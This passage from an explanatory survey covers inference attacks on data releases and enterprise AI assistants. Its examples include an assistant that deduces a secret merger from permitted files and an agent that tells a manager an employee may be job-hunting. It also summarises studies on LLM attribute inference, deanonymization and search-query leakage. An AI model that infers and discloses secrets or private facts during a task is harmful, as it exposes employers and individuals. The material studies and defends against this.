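In the full records, only X, Y and the secret base order nothing but fuel. An adversary who asks what X and Y have in common may think of the aircraft and then suspect the secret base too. In the sample, Y is missing and A seems to order only fuel. X and A do not have the aircraft in common, so the adversary is less likely to make the connection.

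This sample was lucky, because leaving out the fuel orders from A and B would have made the pattern clearer. Clifton therefore used learning theory to calculate how small a random sample must be before an adversary has reason to distrust any pattern found in it.

The calculation concerns classifiers, which are sets of rules that sort cases into groups, such as bases that support the aircraft and bases that do not. V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how complex the classifier can be. Here it is the number of different order patterns that the rules can tell apart. The defender chooses ε, the error rate to force on the adversary. If a perfect classifier of this type exists, the sample size n must satisfy:

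n < (V − 1) / 12ε

For any learning method the adversary uses, there is then some possible population of bases for which that method has at least a 10 per cent chance of producing rules that are wrong at least a fraction ε of the time.

Clifton counts all of one base's orders for one year as a single item in the sample, and assumes that a base places at most two orders for fuel and two for food each month. With ε set at 0.4, the limit depends heavily on the rules the adversary considers:

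| What the rules use | V | Largest sample |
|---|---|---|
| The exact number of fuel and food orders in each month | 9¹², or about 282 billion | about 59 billion base-years |
| Whether fuel orders for the year greatly exceed, roughly equal or fall far below food orders, and whether the total is high or low | 6 | 1 base-year |

The number in the top row is so large because a learner can only guess about patterns it has not seen. If all 282 billion patterns were equally common, a random sample of 59 billion would miss about four-fifths of them. The learner would guess wrong on those half the time, giving an overall error rate of about 40 per cent.

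The limit in the top row is 59 billion base-years of orders, more than any air force has, so an air force could release everything under it. But a sensible adversary would try simple rules first, and the limit in the bottom row is only one base-year. Clifton wanted a method that did not require the defender to know what the adversary was looking for, but the defender still has to estimate how complicated a successful rule would be. A wrong estimate can change the limit from one base-year to billions.

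Simple rules are rarely perfect, so Clifton also gives a formula for imperfect ones. If the best simple rule is right 75 per cent of the time and the defender wants a 15 per cent chance of holding the adversary to 65 per cent, the limit is three base-years. The limits also depend on which theorem the defender uses. In a 1999 conference version, *Protecting Against Data Mining through Samples*, Clifton used 4 instead of 12 in the first formula, which allowed about three times as much data.

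The guarantee is weak in two ways. A 10 per cent chance that the adversary does badly leaves open a 90 per cent chance of doing better. And the formula shows only that some population would mislead the adversary, but that population may not resemble the real one. Clifton thought the populations used in the proof were reasonable to expect in practice, and argued that doubt alone might be enough if checking a result took more effort than it was worth. That effort depends on the secret, and an adversary with satellite photographs could check a suspected air base quite easily.

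A small sample also doesn't protect against rules the adversary already knows. Someone who knows that the aircraft uses unusual amounts of fuel doesn't need to learn this from X and Y, and could become suspicious after seeing a single year of orders from the secret base.

Clifton acknowledges that samples this small, often tens or hundreds of records, would be useless for most statistical work, but they could still give software developers realistic test data. After a leak, the same theory can help estimate what the recipient could have learned, though it soon becomes uninformative as the leaked sample grows. For a random sample of V − 1 items, the worst-case error is at least about 18 per cent. For a sample ten times larger, this lower bound falls to about 2 per cent.

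The theory assumes random samples, but people who query a database choose what they see. Several small independent samples also count as one large sample, so the owner has to track who has received what. Thuraisingham reports that someone at a 1998 data-mining conference suggested giving out no samples. She objects that this could withhold data that is safe to release.

### Parsimonious downgrading

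An organisation that knows which values it wants to hide can choose more precisely what to withhold. Chang and Moskowitz, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed a way to do this in *Parsimonious Downgrading and Decision Trees Applied to the Inference Problem* (1998). Downgrading means releasing HIGH data to LOW users. It is parsimonious if the owner withholds only a little of the data, weighing the loss to LOW users against the gain in secrecy.

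Their example is a table of nine people, in which the owner wants to hide whether Tony got sunburned:

| Name | Hair | Used lotion | Height | Weight | Sunburned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary | blonde | no | average | light | yes |
| Tipper | blonde | no | short | average | yes |
| Janet | blonde | yes | tall | average | no |
| Paula | blonde | yes | short | light | no |
| Bill | brown | yes | short | average | no |
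| Ken | brown | no | tall | heavy | no |
| Al | brown | no | average | heavy | no |
| Newt | red | no | average | heavy | yes |
| Tony | blonde | no | average | heavy | hidden |

The owner first uses the eight complete rows to build a decision tree, which predicts a result through a series of questions. At each step, the software picks the column that leaves the least uncertainty about the result, measured by the same entropy that Denning and Morgenstern used. Hair colour leaves 0.5 bits, lotion 0.61, height 0.69 and weight 0.94, so the tree starts with hair. Everyone with brown hair avoided sunburn, and the one person with red hair got burned. The blondes are split, so the software picks a second column, lotion, which separates them perfectly. The tree predicts that a blonde person who used no lotion got burned, which reveals Tony's result.

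Chang and Moskowitz suggest withholding the lotion values for Hillary and Tipper, the two people the rule is based on. If LOW users need to know about Hillary, the owner can withhold only Tipper's value. LOW users can then still derive the rule, but from only one person, so they have less reason to trust it. Withholding Ken's value would not help, because Ken is not blonde.

The owner has to run the analysis again after making these changes. Even with both lotion values missing, LOW users can divide the blondes by height. Hillary is the only other blonde of average height, and she got burned, so this tree also predicts that Tony did. One person is poor evidence, but the prediction is correct. LOW users who know that sun lotion prevents sunburn could guess that Tony got burned without using a tree.

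Chang and Moskowitz wanted to measure both how much a release leaks and how useful it is, then choose one that was acceptable on both measures. They admitted that they had not properly defined either measure and that sometimes no release would be acceptable. They also recognised that an owner might want to hide the rule itself, since LOW users could later apply it to people whose data had not yet been released. Hiding the rule is closer to BigMart's problem. Saygin, Verykios and Clifton, in *Using Unknowns to Prevent Discovery of Association Rules*, address it by removing selected values to block a given set of rules while keeping the data useful for other purposes, but the owner still has to know which rules to block.

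### Running the attacker's tool first

Clifton and Marks had also suggested mining a planned release for rules that lead from public to sensitive information. BigMart might publish sales by product type and leave out the brands. But if Dedtrees knows that Green dominates one type of paper, a link between skim milk and that type reveals which shoppers Green attracts. BigMart could discover this before publishing by trying to deduce the brands from the planned release, and then change the release.

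Unlike an attacker, the owner can check the predictions in such a test against the hidden values. *On Privacy Preservation against Adversarial Data Mining* (Aggarwal, Pei and Zhang, 2006) uses this check to decide which rules are dangerous. A rule counts as dangerous only if it is reliable in the released data, so that an attacker would believe it, and also usually right about the hidden values.

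Aggarwal and colleagues give the example of Cathy, an assistant who wants to hide her pay level. The released table shows two other assistants, both on level 3, so anyone can infer a rule that assistants are on level 3 and guess that Cathy is too. They show that the table's owner can prevent this by hiding Cathy's job title, so that the rule no longer applies to her, or by hiding values in the other assistants' rows until the rule looks unreliable. They also point out that finding the smallest set of values to hide is NP-hard.

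Using the hidden values to decide what to withhold can itself leak them. Suppose an attacker knows that the owner removes every strong rule that predicts Tony's result correctly. If the released table still contains a strong rule predicting that Tony got burned, the attacker can conclude that he did not. To avoid this, the owner would have to weaken strong rules whether or not their predictions were correct, and so withhold more data.

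Thuraisingham objected more broadly that the owner tests with one tool while the attacker may have several, and that no test can cover every possible inference. Chang and Moskowitz believed that other methods would not predict better than decision trees, which would make a test based on trees cautious. But they had not yet made the comparison, and they acknowledged that LOW users might combine several techniques. Owners can test with more tools, but not with tools that do not exist yet. Klein's proposal to test releases with language models has the same limit.

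Clifton's limit on sample size avoids this weakness because it holds for every learning method, including future ones. But it describes a worst-case population, whereas a test with a mining tool uses the data the owner plans to release. If the tool predicts a hidden value correctly and with confidence, the owner has found a specific problem to fix.

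## How an assistant builds a conclusion from permitted documents

A data-mining program needs many records of one kind to find a pattern. An assistant built on a language model can work from a few documents that have little in common except the company that holds them. Companies buy assistants partly for this ability. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, which introduced such a product in October 2025, argues that the most accurate answer is "often spread across" a customer's documents, messages and other internal tools.

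### One request, step by step

Suppose Rossi manages the accounts team at Ostrey, which makes pumps. Ostrey plans to merge with Veldhout, a Dutch maker of valves, and only nine people at Ostrey are supposed to know. The company has frozen hiring, and Rossi's team is two people short. She asks the company's assistant why the freeze covers her team and when it is likely to end.

Some of the work happens before she asks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe how software splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each. An embedding is a list of numbers, chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When Rossi's question arrives, the assistant goes through these steps:

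1. **Search.** The software looks for passages whose meaning is close to the question. It finds the notice that announced the freeze, and a board paper about the merger.
2. **Permission filter.** Rossi may open the notice but not the board paper, so the software drops the board paper. The model never receives it.
3. **Further searches.** The notice names the finance director as the person who will review the freeze. The assistant searches for the finance director and finds a travel calendar and an invoice for something called Project Linden. A search for "Linden" then finds a legal-hold notice. Rossi may open all three.
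4. **Assembly.** The software puts the question and the passages into a single input. Microsoft calls this grounding in its description of Copilot.
5. **Reasoning.** The model looks for an explanation that fits the passages.
6. **Answer.** The assistant replies and cites the four documents.

Not every assistant searches repeatedly, but OpenAI's can run several searches for one question when the details conflict. The four documents contain the following:

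| Document | Who may open it | What it contains | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring freeze | all 2,000 staff | No hiring in finance, personnel or IT until 30 September, but factories may still hire | Cost cutting |
| Travel calendar | all 2,000 staff | The chief executive, finance director and chief lawyer go to Rotterdam every other week | A large customer |
| Invoice | 40 finance staff | A data room for 60 outside users, for Project Linden | A bank loan |
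| Legal-hold notice | 300 managers | Keep everything about valve prices and competitors, and send questions to the Linden team | A lawsuit |

A data room is a secure online repository where outsiders can inspect a company's confidential documents. A legal hold is an instruction not to delete documents that lawyers or regulators may need.

None of the documents mentions a merger or Veldhout. The model supplies the missing facts from its training. Companies often open a data room before a merger, and they may stop hiring in departments that the merger would duplicate. Competition authorities reviewing a merger ask for papers about prices and rivals. Veldhout has its head office in Rotterdam. The assistant therefore tells Rossi that Ostrey is probably preparing to merge with Veldhout, and that the freeze may last until the deal is complete.

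Some invented figures show how weak clues can add up. Suppose the chance of a merger was 1 in 100 before anyone looked at the documents, and that each document is more likely to exist if a merger is coming:

| Evidence | How many times as likely if a merger is coming | Chance of a merger |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring freeze alone | 2 | 2% |
| Travel calendar alone | 5 | 5% |
| Legal-hold notice alone | 6 | 6% |
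| Invoice alone | 10 | 9% |
| All four | 2 × 5 × 6 × 10 = 600 | 86% |

The four documents raise the odds from 1:99 to 600:99, or about 86 per cent. With a limit of 0.5, this would be a probabilistic inference channel, although no document alone raises the chance above 10 per cent. Multiplying the figures assumes that only a merger connects the documents. A lawsuit against a Dutch competitor could also explain the trips, the data room and the legal hold, so the true chance would be lower. The assistant could well be wrong, but Rossi might still believe it because all four citations are genuine.

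### Why the source labels miss the conclusion

Every document the model received is LOW, so the least upper bound of their labels is LOW. An assistant that labels its answer by its sources will label this one LOW and show it to Rossi, even though the merger is HIGH.

Copilot applies a version of the same rule. Microsoft explains that when Copilot drafts a document from several labeled files, the draft takes the highest-priority label among them. A proposal based on a "Highly Confidential" financial analysis and a "Confidential" briefing becomes "Highly Confidential". This protects secrets that are already in a labeled file, but a draft based on four files with the lowest label also gets the lowest label, even if combining them reveals something more sensitive.

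A label can also list everyone who may read a document, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a 2025 paper on agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Only people on every source's list may read the result. Suppose 12 finance managers are the only people on the lists for all four of Ostrey's documents. The software could then stop Rossi from forwarding the answer to all 2,000 staff, even though nothing had identified it as secret.

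Combining the documents' access lists could not keep the answer from Rossi. The permission filter admits only documents she may open, so she is on every document's list and therefore on the combined list.

More recent systems for agents keep the rule. *SPA* (2026) treats each step of a task as at least as confidential as its most sensitive input. *Flowsh* (2026), which controls the commands an agent runs on a computer, combines the labels of all inputs that may have influenced an output. The resulting label is sometimes too strict because some of those inputs had no effect. This errs on the side of caution if the secret is in one of the inputs. The label on Rossi's answer, by contrast, is too loose.

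*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through language models as an open problem. One proposal in the paper is to measure how much information an output carries about each labeled input. This measure could be used to relax the label on a summary that reveals almost nothing about a secret file. It would not raise the label on Rossi's answer, because the merger is not in any of the inputs.

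This limits a recommendation by Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*. They use the term compositional leakage for cases where several responses, each within policy, together disclose something that none discloses alone. They advise builders who can adopt only one advanced safeguard to choose information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and tracks them through the system. It is the only safeguard in their comparison that covers both compositional leakage and inference across a session. But it can stop a combination only if one of the pieces has a restrictive label or somebody has written a rule about the combination, and neither is true at Ostrey.

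Labeling more sources would help only if the labels carried over to the model's answer. Suppose Ostrey marks the invitations to the Rotterdam meetings as confidential. Microsoft warns that in Copilot Chat such a label covers the body of an invitation but not its date, time or recipients. An answer based only on those details appears without the label, and a recipient's email address could be enough to identify Veldhout.

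### What differs from a database

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares this situation with the classical inference problem and finds that the principle still applies but the mechanisms do not. Researchers designed methods such as query auditing for statistical queries on fixed data, whereas an agent uses ordinary language to combine records, tickets and messages that keep changing.

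The most useful difference from a database is that the assistant writes the conclusion down. A database released records and the user did the reasoning, so Yip's detector had to work out from past answers what the user might have deduced. Ostrey's assistant writes a sentence about a merger, and a person or another program could read that sentence before Rossi does. The citations also show which documents contributed, and OpenAI lets administrators of its enterprise product obtain conversation logs.

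Checking the answer is valuable because nobody can reliably predict it. Tallam points out that a neural network combines the sources, and its behaviour has no formal specification. But a check that looks for the word "merger" would miss an answer that lists the trips, the data room, the freeze and the legal hold and leaves Rossi to draw the conclusion. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports a small group of failures of this kind, in which an agent removed the sensitive detail from a message but left enough context for the recipient to infer it. Rossi could also ask about each document separately, and then no single answer would look suspicious.

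Finding scattered facts in a company also takes less effort now. Like Binns's long paths through a schema, they used to be hard for people to notice. Rossi could always have opened the calendar and the invoice, but she had no reason to read them together. A press report that Slashdot quoted in November 2024 described the same change for single files. Some companies had given all staff access to sensitive documents, which caused little trouble until Copilot could find them. *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief said AI tools could speed up intelligence work that takes days or weeks.

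According to Terrill, a defense official said the Pentagon took down weapons-testing reports that were already public because foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US military vulnerabilities. Critics suspect the real aim is to reduce oversight. In August 2026, the watchdog group POGO found that the Pentagon had removed the links but left many of the files at their old addresses. Anyone who knew an address, or found it through a search engine, could still open the file. POGO has since published its own copies of the reports.

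The assistant also uses knowledge that the closed-world assumption leaves out. Rossi may never have heard of a data room, but the model was trained on text about thousands of mergers. When OpenAI launched its product, users could not search the web while it was consulting company documents. This restriction kept out recent news but not what the model had learned in training. Ostrey has a small advantage as the defender because it can test what its own assistant infers, whereas a database designer could only guess what each user knew. The test would not cover a different model that Rossi uses at home.

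A document collection also has no schema to search for second paths, and checking combinations of whole documents instead is not feasible. A collection of 10,000 documents contains about 50 million pairs and more than 400 trillion sets of four, and almost all of these combinations reveal nothing.

Finally, the user may not be looking for a secret. Ashby and colleagues saw the main threat as an insider who is allowed to see some of the information and tries to infer the rest. They mentioned artificial intelligence as a related field in which inferring new facts was a goal. Rossi wanted to fill two vacancies, and the assistant inferred the merger because it was trying to give her a useful answer.

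### Clearances, need-to-know and restricted libraries

Most companies do not have clearances. Ashby and colleagues distinguish formal need-to-know, in which an organisation officially grants a person access to a compartment, from informal need-to-know, in which whoever holds a document decides whether a colleague's job requires it. Inference research up to 1996 did not cover the informal kind, so its results do not automatically apply to Ostrey. The logic of inference is the same, but Ostrey's permissions are much less reliable evidence of what it wants to protect. Somebody may have shared the travel calendar with all staff years ago to help them book meetings, without considering what it could reveal about a merger.

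Intelligence agencies come closer to the setting of multilevel databases. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes assistants that search a secure library of classified documents and pass the relevant ones to a commercial model on secure servers. An analyst who works on Iraq has a library about Iraq, so the assistant has no documents to draw on if the analyst asks about spies in China. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares files for such systems, says that without this separation "compartmentalization goes out the window".

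Separate libraries prevent direct disclosure across subjects, but the assistant can still combine anything the analyst may read within one library. Two reports about Iraq could together identify a source whom neither report names. A smaller library reduces this risk but makes the assistant less useful. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, describes a similar dilemma in which a model given enough secret material to do its job holds too much secret information.

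German also reports that these systems often erase questions and answers when a session ends. This keeps secrets from accumulating in the assistant, but it removes the record that query-history control depends on, unless the agency keeps a log elsewhere.

Far more people are involved at the unclassified level. The Defense Department launched the assistant platform GenAI.mil in December 2025, and officials later said more than a million people had signed on. Lawfare reports that the platform may handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, and that the department opened it to all service members, civilian staff and contractors. All of this material is LOW compared with a secret, even where a compilation of it would qualify for classification. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that in May 2026 the department also announced agreements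 with eight companies to deploy their AI systems on its classified networks.

### Whether the answer is a breach

Some people would say that Rossi was entitled to the assistant's answer because she could have opened all four documents. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that everyone who receives an answer must have permission for any content that went into it. Rossi's answer passes this test if "content" means the passages the assistant used. Software can apply the test consistently, and employees can predict the result. The test also avoids forbidding an assistant to infer what an attentive employee could infer, which would be odd, since Rossi would not have broken any access rule by working out the merger herself.

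The opposing view is that Ostrey's rule protected the merger, not the files. The company limited the news to nine people, and Rossi now knows it too. The inference problem always involves people who are allowed to read the sources, so Rossi's permission to read them cannot show that the problem is absent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that existing ways of classifying sensitive data are inadequate for agents, because sensitivity can arise from inference. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes that limits on an agent must cover what it derives as well as which tools it may use.

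Some legal writers go further when the inference is about a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loan-servicing agent that uses information a customer provided for another purpose to infer that she is a woman in a small town. It argues that the inference is unlawful even if no discrimination follows, because nobody told her that the company would process her data for this purpose. The argument is untested before the responsible regulator. It would not apply to an inference about a merger, but it could apply if Ostrey's assistant concluded from calendars and absence notices that one of Rossi's staff was ill.

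Companies already accept that a person may be allowed to read a file but not to process it with AI. In Microsoft's system, if a user has the right to view an encrypted document but not to copy text from it, Copilot gives the user a link but no summary. iHLS's *Productivity Tool or Privacy Risk?* describes a fault, discovered in January 2026, that let Copilot summarise emails in users' own Sent and Draft folders despite confidentiality labels meant to keep automated tools out. The users could presumably read those emails already, but Microsoft still treated the behaviour as a fault and corrected it. The case shows that a rule can restrict software separately from people, but not that drawing a conclusion from unrestricted files breaks a rule.

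Much of the disagreement is about who made the inference. Rossi deduced nothing herself. If the assistant is her tool, like a calculator, its reasoning counts as hers and she has inferred the merger from LOW data. If it is part of Ostrey's information system, Ostrey has told her about the merger, which looks the same to her as direct disclosure.

The second description fits this case better, because Ostrey chose the assistant, connected it to the files and could have checked its answers, while Rossi asked only about hiring. It would fit less well if Rossi had copied the four documents into her own assistant and asked what the company was hiding. The permission filter did not fail in either case. But Ostrey failed to keep the merger secret, and it would be unfair to blame Rossi for reading the reply. Ashby and colleagues note that an employee who violates informal need-to-know may be fired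 or sued, a penalty that makes little sense for someone who received the secret without asking for it.

The assistant also did not clearly disobey an instruction, since nobody had told it that the merger was secret. Ashby and colleagues complained that designers often label tables without stating what information the labels are meant to protect, and Ostrey did much the same with its files. Stating in the assistant's instructions that the merger is secret would make the rule clear, but it would also put the secret into the input for every employee's question.

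## Evidence that language models infer undisclosed facts

Ostrey's merger is an invented example, so it cannot show how often real models reach such conclusions or get them wrong. Researchers have tested related abilities since 2023, mostly on personal information. Few of these tests closely resemble Rossi's question about the hiring freeze, and some count a fact as inferred when the text almost states it outright.

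### Personal details in online posts

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether language models could infer personal details from people's Reddit comments. In one example, someone complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

The researchers read 5,814 comments from 520 public profiles and looked for eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. They rated how certain they were of each answer and how hard it had been to find, and kept the 1,066 answers they were at least quite certain of. They then gave nine models the same comments and asked for three guesses per attribute. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5 per cent of the time. It did best on sex (98 per cent) and worst on income (63 per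 cent).

These figures measure agreement with other readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users whether the answers were true. The readers also had more information than the models, since they could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the hardest cases. In a separate test on 1,900 Twitter users whose gender was on record, GPT-4 identified gender correctly 90 per cent of the time. The best program in a 2018 competition on similar data scored 82 per cent, and random guessing would score 50 per cent.

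Some of the Reddit answers hardly needed inferring. About a quarter of them were at the easiest level, where a typical comment mentions having "a Masters degree in my pocket". A better test of inference came when Staab and colleagues used commercial software to blank out the places, dates, ages, organisations and numbers it detected. They repeated the test for the five attributes that the software covered:

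| Difficulty for a human reader | GPT-4 correct, original text | GPT-4 correct, blanked text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The software helped most where the text had stated the fact. It helped much less with clues such as local slang, and GPT-4 still named the right location 55 per cent of the time. The bottom row covers only 13 answers, so its figures are rough.

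The test scored the models only on attributes that a person had inferred, so it doesn't show what GPT-4 would say about someone who had left no clues. Even on these attributes, GPT-4's first guess was wrong about one time in seven.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the comparison of its speed and cost with human labelling may be the result that has held up best. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles. They estimated that one person running their script could do the same work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost.

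### Clues in an assistant's messages

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested what assistants reveal about users when writing on their behalf. Each invented user had 30 facts in the assistant's memory, three of which pointed to a private matter such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or debt. The assistant answered a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking, and a second model read the reply and guessed the private matter. The test allowed for the chance that a guess was right by luck.

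The researchers then ran the same task without the three private facts and subtracted the second result from the first. If the reader named diabetes in 30 per cent of cases with the private facts and 5 per cent without them, the score would be 25. The results below are for assistants that had instructions to share only what the recipient needed:

| Model | Reply named the private matter | Reader's first guess was right, after subtraction |
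|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% |

Every reply from GPT-6.1 Sol would have passed a check for forbidden words, but the reader could often tell what the user was hiding. The reader needed no special software, whereas the attack by Fairoze and colleagues on secret numbers did. A typical clue was a request for a small fridge to store temperature-sensitive medication.

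The scores somewhat overstate how often a single reply leaks, because the researchers generated five replies to each request and counted a leak if any of them revealed the undisclosed fact. Some clues were also almost explicit. For example, a reply that mentions carrying insulin on a flight makes diabetes obvious to most readers without naming it.

Most of the stored facts named the private matter, so the assistant usually did not have to infer what it was supposed to keep private. Removing these explicit mentions made almost no difference. GPT-6.1 Sol's score went from 21.0 to 20.6 per cent when its memory only implied the private matter, for example by listing diabetes supplies but not the diagnosis.

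An assistant that writes to hotels and colleagues is realistic office software, though here the recipient learns about the user, whereas Rossi learned about her employer. The leakage rate also doesn't count false conclusions, even though a reader who wrongly decides that a colleague is pregnant could do real harm.

### Identifying anonymous authors

Several inferred details together may be enough to identify a person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 people who post on the technology forum Hacker News and whose identities were known because they had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers used a model to remove names, links and usernames from the profiles, then asked an agent with web search to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each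 attempt cost between $1 and $4.

People who advertise their identity are probably easier to find than people who hide it. A smaller test used interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and named 11. The researchers judged nine of these names correct and two wrong, but had no confirmed list of identities to check them against.

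For a larger test, Lermen and colleagues built a program that starts with a LinkedIn profile and looks for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. The program compares embeddings of the summaries to find the 100 closest accounts.
3. A model picks the likeliest of these, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
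4. The stronger model states how confident it is, and the program gives no answer below a chosen level.

Raising that level makes the answers more reliable but leaves more people unidentified. The researchers therefore reported how many of the 987 people the program found when 90 or 99 per cent of its answers were correct:

| Method | Found, with 90% of answers correct | Found, with 99% of answers correct |
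|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings only (steps 1 and 2) | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method comes from an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It needs structured data such as ratings, and it performed poorly even after the researchers converted people's jobs, cities and programming languages into a list of attributes.

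Everyone in this test had an account to find, which makes the program look more accurate than it would be if some people had none. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom only 100 have an account on the forum, and the program finds 50 of them. If it also names an account for 50 of the other 9,900 people, half of its answers are wrong. To keep 90 per cent of its answers correct, it would have to give no answer much more often. In another test, which matched Reddit users' earlier comments to their later ones, a version of the program still found about 9 per cent of the people who had a match when only one person in 10,000 had one.

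The amount of text also matters. When the researchers matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, they identified 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more, again with 90 per cent of proposed matches correct.

The names were missing from the text in all these tests, although the models may have seen some of the original posts in training. The attacker is an outsider with web access, but a company could create a similar risk by letting managers read both an anonymous staff survey and years of signed messages. A survey with a few short answers would, however, give a model far less information than a Hacker News account.

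### Facts spread over training documents

A model can also infer an unstated fact during training, before anyone asks it a question. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied this with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen documents. In one of their five tasks, the documents gave only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. When asked afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris without having any of the distances in its input.

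The researchers compared fine-tuning with putting the training examples into the model's input, and found that fine-tuning worked in some cases where the other method failed. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5. The researchers deliberately left the hidden fact out of every document, but their tests were artificial puzzles, and they called for more realistic ones.

Models have shown similar abilities in other settings. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training documents to make inferences about examples they see later. It also cites research in which models trained on examples of a behaviour could describe it without having read a description of it. These experiments support the general finding but do not repeat the five original tasks.

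This matters if a company fine-tunes one model on all its files. Permission-filtered retrieval would then offer little protection, because filtering a document out of the input does not remove what the model has learned from it. Suppose Ostrey trained a model on ten years of pay records, and the salaries followed a secret formula. The model might be able to state the formula to an employee who had no permission to open any of the records. These experiments did not test a case like that, and the problem does not arise with an assistant that only retrieves documents when someone asks a question.

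### Company documents behind web searches

An assistant that reads private files and searches the web sends part of what it has read to the search provider. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much an observer could learn from the searches alone. They wrote 1,001 tasks based on emails, spreadsheets and reports from three fictional companies. Each task is a chain of questions, usually with some answers in the company's files and others on the web.

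In one example, the agent first has to find out how much online traffic grew in 2020 at a shop called Lee's Market. The answer, 15 per cent, is in a private file. The next question is about something else that was 15 per cent, and its answer is on the web. The agent searches the web twice for the shop's traffic growth, then searches for the second fact and includes the 15 per cent figure. An observer who sees all three searches can guess that traffic at Lee's Market grew by 15 per cent, although no single search contains that fact.

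The observer in the experiment was another language model, and the researchers scored it in three ways:

- **Intent:** it works out what the agent is researching.
- **Answers:** it correctly answers questions about the private files.
- **Full information:** it states a true private fact without seeing any questions.

The main measure, privacy leakage, is the share of tasks in which the observer got at least one answer or statement wholly or partly right. It ranged from 9.7 to 42.9 per cent across six models. Completely correct statements made without a prompting question were rarer, at 2.3 to 14.6 per cent.

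It is unclear how much of this is inference, because some searches contain a private figure next to the company's name. The leakage rate also does not subtract what the observer could have guessed without seeing any searches, whereas Huang and colleagues used their control to do this. The rate does not count false claims either. The observer could make two claims for every question in the chain, and one correct claim was enough for a leak however many others were wrong.

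Telling the agent to protect private information reduced leakage from 9.7 to 1.9 per cent for Gemma4-31B-IT but did not change it for StepFun-3.5-Flash. The instruction seemed to work mainly by making agents search the web less.

Gurung and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to reveal less while doing the research. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each new batch of searches would reveal something private, both alone and together with recent searches. The agent lost reward if the new batch was revealing in itself or made the combination more revealing. For example, the earlier searches might have a probability of 0.4, the new batch 0.2, and the two together 0.9. The penalty starts at 0.5, so the agent would lose no reward for the batch alone but would lose 0.4 for what the batch added to the combination. This method applies the idea behind query-history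 control to the agent's own searches, although it uses the history only in training.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Tasks solved | Privacy leakage | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 11.7% |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 17.1% |
| Trained for tasks and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 0.6% |

Training the agent only to solve tasks made it search more and leak more. When training also included the privacy penalty, the agent still made more web searches than before training, but worded them differently. The share of searches that named the company fell from 43 to 17 per cent, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17 to 5 per cent. The test tasks involved a company that was not in the training data, so the agent had not just learned to avoid one name.

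The model that judged these results had also labelled the classifier's training data, so the agent might have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring on 100 tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 as both observer and judge. Leakage was higher throughout than with the first judge, but it still fell sharply, from 52.0 to 14.3 per cent. Opus could still identify the trained agent's research topic in about three-quarters of the tasks, and that alone could be damaging if the topic were a merger.

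A simpler defence did fairly well without any training. Before sending each search, software removed the company's name and other names and details that the agent had seen in the private files. This reduced the untrained model's leakage from 34.0 to 11.6 per cent, and the model solved as many tasks as before. Ostrey could also turn off web search while its assistant reads company files, as OpenAI did when it launched its product.

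Like real office research, these tasks combine private files with the web, but few employees would ask such contrived chains of questions. The observer is also an outsider with no right to see the files, so the experiment does not test what the assistant tells its own user.

### Combining records during ordinary tasks

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example closer to Rossi's case. An employee asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It then mentions in the report, which goes to the employee's manager, that the employee may be looking for another job.

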